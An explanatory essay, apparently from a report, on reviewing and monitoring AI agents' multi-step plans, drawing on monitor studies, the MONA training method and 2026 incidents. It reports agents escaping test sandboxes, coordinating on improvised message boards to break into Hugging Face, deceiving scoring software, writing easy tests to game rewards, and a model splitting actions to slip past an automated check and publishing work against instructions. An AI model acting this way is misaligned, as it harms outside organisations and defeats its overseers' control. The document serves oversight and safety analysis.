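A monitor's accuracy can depend as much on what it judges as on how much it reads. Pramod and colleagues also tested cases in which the harmful instruction came from a document or tool that the agent consulted, not from the user. The monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the requests performed at about chance level. The monitor that read the same text but judged the agent's latest action flagged more than 99 percent of the harmful transcripts within the same limit on false alarms. A plan reviewer should therefore ask what the steps will do, because steps with a harmless purpose can still be harmful in combination.

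False alarms are more common in conversations that come close to real harm. When the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it reached one, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations on most of the models that ran them, well above the 10 percent limit. Monitors that read whole conversations can still miss attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that a sequential monitor raised an alarm in only 12 percent of the conversations in which an attack succeeded.

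### When the parts are in different accounts

A monitor that reads one agent's entire history still has no record of what other agents are doing. In Franco and Gershenson's example, two monitors each pass half of a dangerous computation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that keeps evidence from many accounts. One AI model divided cybersecurity tasks among other agents in separate accounts, and the researchers mixed the results with many harmless conversations.

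Their monitor works in three stages. First, an ordinary monitor scores how suspicious each new request is. Software then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough evidence, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to block the new one. Few requests reach the last stage, so about 99 percent of traffic is hardly delayed.

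| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

An attack counted as detected if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, which helps explain why the ordinary monitor did fairly well. Combining evidence raised detection by about 10 percentage points with a similar number of false alarms, and it caught attacks after about 30 percent fewer attacker steps. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and a popular AI service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor,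 and their attempts led to improvements, but the researchers accept that a determined attacker could still complete part of a task.

This method would probably miss the hospital's problem. It groups similar requests, and a request to shorten backups does not look much like a request to pause integrity checks, even though both affect the same records. The hospital's register lists changes by what they affect, so it could group these requests correctly, but somebody would first have to record that backups and checks protect the same records.

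### Teaching an agent to use what it has read

If a model responds safely when told of a danger, those responses can be used to train it to notice the danger without being told. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) took agents partway through tasks whose harm built up over several requests. They told the same model the harmful goal and recorded its safe response, then trained an addition to the model to produce that response from the task history alone. Before each action, the addition condenses the history into a small set of numbers that influence what the agent does next.

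The researchers tested three small models on 365 harmful tasks. The agents completed the harm in 48 to 66 percent of these tasks without the addition and in 0 to 8 percent with it. With the addition, they also refused none of 50 harmless tasks, though by the rule of three the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 6 percent. With a competing method that keeps a running record of safety concerns and checks each action against it, the agents completed the harm in 20 to 34 percent of the harmful tasks and wrongly refused 5 of the 50 harmless ones.

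The unmodified agents had access to the same history, so the improvement came from training and not from extra information. Dai and colleagues trained the addition only on tasks with files, but it worked about as well with eight other kinds of tool. It helped much less when harmful instructions came from material that the agent read during its work. In that case, the rate of harm for one model fell only from 21 percent to 13 percent.

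An agent like this might refuse to delete the hospital's old database, but the hospital would still need someone else to review the plan. A critic can't read the numbers behind the agent's decision as an explanation. If the agent goes ahead, the critic can't tell from those numbers whether it judged the backups adequate or never connected them to the deletion.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

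Detecting harmful combinations doesn't remove a planner's reasons for producing them, and training can create such reasons by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high reward. Suppose the hospital's vendor rewards a planner for migrations that finish with few reported errors. If the planner pauses the integrity checks early, fewer errors are reported, so training strengthens the habit of pausing them, even if the planner never intended to hide anything.

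Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2025 called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it. If *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and the plan has *T* steps, the credit for step *t* is, in the simplest version,

*r<sub>t</sub>* + *r<sub>t+1</sub>* + … + *r<sub>T</sub>*.

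MONA replaces everything after the first term with *a<sub>t</sub>*, an overseer's approval of the step:

*r<sub>t</sub>* + *a<sub>t</sub>*.

The overseer judges how useful the step is likely to be, without waiting to see what happens. The training therefore uses the overseer's prediction of later outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves.

For example, suppose that pausing the checks earns nothing at the time and 5 points later, because fewer people report errors. Ordinary training would credit the pause with 5 points. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no benefit to the hospital in the pause might give it −1, and training would discourage it, even if the overseer never discovers that the pause conceals errors. But the overseer must not revise the approval after seeing the results, because a migration with few reported errors would make the pause look like a good idea.

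Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three test environments.

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA its tests stayed useful and more of its programs were correct.
- A language model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. The rewards were biased by nationality. Ordinary training led the model to pass the nationality on through the summary, and MONA did not.
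- A simple agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could earn more by interfering with the camera and delivering extra boxes. Ordinary training taught it to do so, whereas with MONA it delivered one box.

MONA agents can earn less reward than ordinary ones. This does no harm when the extra reward would have come from cheating, but some long-term strategies are good for reasons that an overseer cannot foresee. For example, a planner might find by trial and error that moving the outpatient clinics first prevents the new system from overloading three days later. Ordinary training would reinforce this strategy, but MONA would do so only if the overseer could see its benefit beforehand. An agent trained with MONA may therefore do little better than its overseer's foresight allows. Developers could reduce this problem by giving overseers more time or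 AI assistance, but this would slow training.

MONA also does not make step review safe. It removes one reason for a planner to set up a harmful combination of steps, but an overseer who judges one step at a time could still sincerely approve all three of the hospital's dangerous steps. A planner could still learn to win approval with a persuasive write-up. Two of the three environments had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about plans with 40.

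### What these tests leave out

Researchers constructed nearly all of these tasks. Pramod and colleagues had one model write the agents' messages and simulate the tools' replies, and Feng and colleagues discarded tasks that would not run. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often real plans do harm. Comparisons that change only one thing, such as the same booking with and without a sentence about the pregnancy, are more dependable. Even in these comparisons, a model could have read about the dangers many times, whereas it could not learn from a textbook that this hospital's backups now expire three days before its checks resume.

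Most of the tests do not include a planner either. The researchers supplied the sequence of requests, and the agent either followed it or stopped. Brown and colleagues come closest to testing an AI planner against a weaker reviewer, because a model divided the work itself and the monitor ran on an older, smaller model than the agents that carried it out. But their planner could not solve any of a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks without help from stronger agents. None of these results shows how a reviewer would do against a planner that understands the consequences of its plan better than any of its critics. People would most want an independent review in that case, and the critics' approval would also be hardest to interpret.

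In these experiments, people mostly checked the researchers' materials. Zhou and colleagues asked two annotators about 36 of their 150 dangerous combinations. The annotators would not have carried out any of the harmful versions as asked, and they approved the harmless ones in 71 of 72 judgements. These were short cases with the relevant facts at hand. None of the experiments measured how often a hospital reviewer would notice the three dangerous changes among 40 steps at the end of a long day, after approving dozens of harmless plans.

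The hospital could test its own reviewers by occasionally including a rehearsal plan with all three steps among the real ones, and at other times a harmless version in which the checks pause for 4 days instead of 10. Counting how often the reviewers stop each version would give the detection and false-alarm rates of the people who will make the decision.

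## Incidents with AI agents in 2026: what was noticed and when

The researchers in those experiments knew which tasks were dangerous. Drug regulators usually have to work from reports of individual reactions, and the nearest equivalent for AI agents is a few incidents that became known in 2026. In most of them, agents entered or probed someone else's computer systems.

The largest incident began while OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can break into software. OpenAI meant the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. The agents got around both restrictions, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

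OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and then gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. OpenAI's agents had also probed a web portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The last row of the table is about an unreleased OpenAI model that published its work without permission.

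| Incident | When agents acted | When someone noticed | Who noticed | Disclosure | Could people undo the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Within days; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Partly: they could end the access but not recall copied data |
| OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI knew in August | Unclear | 10 September, to the government | Unclear |
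| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | Partly: they could end the access, but not make anyone forget what the models had read |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI gives no date | Soon afterwards | OpenAI | 20 July | No: other people had already used the work |

### How long discovery took

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about four days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that looks for unusual activity and a language model that separates real signals from routine noise. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it to its own agents. OpenAI learned of the Medicare case after 6 to 11 weeks, and Anthropic's earliest case came to light after 12 to 16 weeks.

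These delays are short compared with the 4.2 years a drug typically takes to reach its first safety event. But only Hugging Face's delay was short enough for a plan like the hospital's, where monitoring has to catch a problem within the 7-day recovery window.

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Records of the earliest incident had existed for about three months, so the delay had little to do with the difficulty of finding the evidence. A hospital that logs every step its agents take may likewise learn nothing from the log until a nurse's complaint prompts someone to read it.

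The victims were not a reliable source of reports either. According to The State of AI, Anthropic said that two of the three organisations had not noticed the breach. Doctors don't report most drug reactions, but they at least see the patient, whereas an organisation may not know that an agent has entered its systems.

### Harm during testing

The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases happened during tests, so they resemble injuries in a drug trial more than injuries from an approved drug. But patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and Hugging Face had not.

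A rehearsal is one of the best sources of evidence about a plan, but a misconfigured test environment can let it affect real systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured test environments. If a hospital's duplicate server has a forgotten connection to the real database, rehearsing a deletion there could delete real records. Reviewers should ask for proof that the rehearsal is isolated before they ask for its results.

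In these tests, engineers gave the agents a task and an environment to work in, and the agents chose the steps without a reviewer approving a plan. The incidents therefore cannot show how often reviewers would approve a harmful plan. They are better evidence about monitoring, which an operator would need even if someone had reviewed the plan.

These incidents are also poor evidence of how often agents do harm in ordinary use. OpenAI (2026) had switched off its product safeguards to measure the most its models could do. In a later experiment, the company found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same benchmark.

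Anthropic's review includes a count of the cases in which nothing happened, which reports of drug reactions usually lack. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports 6 affected runs out of 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. But the count covers one kind of harm. The review looked specifically for signs that models could get online from within a test, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Nobody has published a comparable total for the plans that companies' agents carry out every day.

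The proportion was far higher at OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 3.5 percent of them joined the attack.

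Many of these agents joined because others had already found a way in and told them about it, so their failures were not independent. The rule of three assumes that one case doesn't affect the next. A thousand agents could finish their work without trouble and the next thousand could fail together, if one of them left a message that the others could read. When several agents carry out a plan, reviewers should be wary of counting each agent's clean run as separate evidence.

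### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and found instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
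- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and later rebuilt it.
- **7 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
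- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A separate alarm about OpenAI's own systems led staff to investigate.
- **20 July:** Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

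Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. The failure to act is more instructive for plan review. By 27 June, two weeks before the attack, somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board and the test that had produced it. Yet according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know the board existed or understand why communication among the agents mattered.

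OpenAI's teams each held part of the evidence, much as the hospital's departments each hold part of its plan. An outage looks like a maintenance problem to someone who doesn't know that agents have been passing messages through the service. A shared register of changes would help only if it also included alarms, so that whoever restarts a plan can find the warnings from earlier runs.

OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning during more of its tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgement after studying what the agents had done. The alarm of 27 June had also already given staff much more than a day's warning, and an earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test.

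The company now also requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, just as drug approval puts it on the sponsor. Reviewers could write the same rule into a plan.

Whether 30 minutes is fast enough depends on the step. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. At that average rate of about 160 an hour, agents could have taken another 80 actions while staff spent 30 minutes deciding. The agents needed almost 13 hours to extend their access from one part of Hugging Face's systems to several others. A pause after 30 minutes would probably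 have prevented much of this, but it would not prevent a deletion that takes seconds. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alarms to shut down the activity automatically.

### Why the agents did it

The first explanation of the attack was that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face reached this conclusion from its own evidence, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in its first disclosure. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they got the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

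Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This suggests giving agents an acceptable way to stop, a remedy that the first explanation did not suggest. OpenAI says it now rewards its models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

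Suppose a hospital tells an agent to copy every record, and 50 old files are unreadable. If only a complete copy counts as success, the agent has a reason to look for other ways to get the missing data, perhaps from systems nobody meant it to use. Reviewers should ask what the agent will do when a step cannot succeed, and the plan should let it report the 50 files and wait.

It took another trial to settle what the early evidence about rofecoxib meant. Interpreting the early evidence about the agents required investigators with access to over a thousand transcripts, although they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

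Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated misstated the agent's actions in places, always on a small scale, because agents had tried to deceive the scoring software. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring software and monitors ultimately use. These statements may or may not conflict, which is hard to judge because the outside investigators published their report before seeing OpenAI's. In either case, a transcript is reliable evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

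The investigation was only partly independent. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI also chose the period that the investigators examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, so the account of who noticed what in May and June relies on OpenAI's own statements.

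An FDA inspector can look at a drug company's records from earlier months without the company's permission. Soon after OpenAI's first disclosure in July, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An operator could agree in advance to let an outside investigator read all of a plan's records, including those from before anything visibly went wrong.

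### Cleaning up

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on its own systems and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages.

Neither company could reverse everything. Agents had copied some private data to a public page, and deleting the page does not remove copies that other people may have made. Stopping the agents also took longer than staff first thought. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

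After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the first message board, but the agents still had the same aims and found another way out within days. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. If the hospital has to restore its records, it should also look for accounts, scheduled jobs and altered settings that its agents left on other systems.

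After the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to use commercial AI models to work out what the agents had done, but safeguards blocked the models from processing the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that they say would normally take days. Time spent finding a suitable tool adds to the stopping time, so an operator should choose one before the plan begins.

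### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a different problem. Staff were using an unreleased model internally under monitoring. The model could work by itself for very long periods and often kept trying to get around restrictions, whereas earlier models had usually given up.

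In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on the company's internal messaging service. The model instead spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have stopped it, then posted the result publicly, as the contest's instructions required. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

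This is a small example of an irreversible effect. OpenAI could close the post quickly, but closing it did not remove the idea from other people's work. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the contest may have benefited. If the model had published a patient's medical history instead, closing the post would not have undone the disclosure either.

In another case, an automated check blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then split the work into actions that would not trigger the check individually, and told the user openly that it was doing this to avoid the check. The check missed the workaround because it examined each action separately, but a reviewer who compared the actions with the model's stated intention would have caught it. Unlike the split in the hospital's plan, this one was deliberate, but it defeats step review for the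 same reason.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of such incidents. Before restoring limited access, it made several changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, having found that models recalled them less well during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction.
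- It made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions.

If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The pause works as a hold point that nobody has to place in advance, which suits an adaptive plan, where the dangerous step may not exist yet when reviewers approve the rest. But it comes only after the monitor detects something wrong, so reviewers would still want fixed hold points before steps they already know are irreversible.

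To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The replays were an imperfect test because the model might not misbehave the same way twice.

OpenAI rated everything that the safeguards missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. That rating is reasonable if severity means the damage done, but a plan reviewer should care more about what would have happened if the command had worked, because a similar command might work next time.

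OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access, but that claim covers only activity under the new monitoring. The ExploitGym agents had been working without these safeguards, and OpenAI had focused most of its monitoring effort on staff's everyday use of its models rather than on tests. An operator that monitors its approved plans closely could likewise fail to monitor rehearsals, discarded drafts and small jobs that nobody thought worth reviewing.

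### How often people say yes

Many agents ask a person for permission before a sensitive action, which is a form of step review. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of these requests. In February it had reported that new users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. As they gain experience, people seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it.

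An approval rate of 93 percent doesn't prove that reviewers were careless. If only 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. The rate also doesn't show why people refused the other 7 percent. They may have preferred a different way of writing the program.

It suggests that a series of approvals might give little protection. If reviewers approved 93 percent of requests regardless of danger, all three of the hospital's harmful steps would get through 80 percent of the time (0.93<sup>3</sup>). Reading more carefully might not help much, because a person who sees only the request itself has no good reason to refuse a shorter backup period. That person needs information beyond the request more than another reminder to be careful.

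AI reviewers do not get tired of permission requests. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model examines actions that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI tested this on records from the Hugging Face incident and found that the second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is good evidence that reviewing individual steps can stop obvious harm, such as breaking into another company's server, which is plainly wrong even out of context. It is little evidence about harm that depends on a combination of ordinary steps.

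OpenAI's trajectory monitor still leaves the final decision to the user. This could work better than routine permission requests if the monitor rarely interrupts and shows which earlier actions caused concern. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. If most of the monitor's pauses are false alarms, users may learn to approve its requests automatically too.

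### Deadlines for reporting

Drug companies must report certain reactions by a fixed deadline. California and the European Union now impose similar duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it.

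| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for drugs on sale | Serious and unexpected reactions | 15 days |
| US rules for drug trials | Serious and unexpected suspected reactions | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
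| EU code of practice | Serious incidents involving the company's model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

SB 53 and the drug-safety rules set similar reporting deadlines, but different events trigger them. A drug company has to report a single patient's unexpected hospital stay, even without proof that the drug caused it. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have killed or injured someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

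It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would qualify. Nobody died, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The agents did try to deceive the scoring software during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. A serious cyberattack is a clearer case under the EU code. However, the main model involved was an internal prototype, and the AI Act's duties centre on models that companies place on the European market.

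Shorter deadlines would have changed little in that case. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after finding the last of its three incidents. Most of the delay came before discovery, when no reporting deadline applied yet. The Medicare case is different, because OpenAI told the government between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. If OpenAI learned of it before 26 August, it took longer than a drug company is allowed to take to report a serious unexpected reaction.

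If the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, the company can benefit from not looking. Drug regulators reduce this problem by requiring companies to review safety information from every source, including medical journals and foreign regulators. An equivalent rule would require AI companies to search their own logs, which Anthropic did only after a competitor's disclosure.

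The hospital's lost allergy records would probably not count as a critical safety incident in California, even if a patient later had a severe reaction. The agents would have followed an approved plan, so it would be hard to say anyone had lost control of a model. The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to health that a model causes indirectly, but the duty to report falls on the model's developer, who may never hear about the patient.

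The hospital could fill this gap with a contract that requires the vendor to tell it within a day whenever an agent anywhere acts outside an approved plan. The hospital would report its own cases to the vendor in return, and both would report whether or not anyone was harmed. The alarm of 27 June would have met that standard, and so would a single missing allergy that a nurse noticed before giving the drug.
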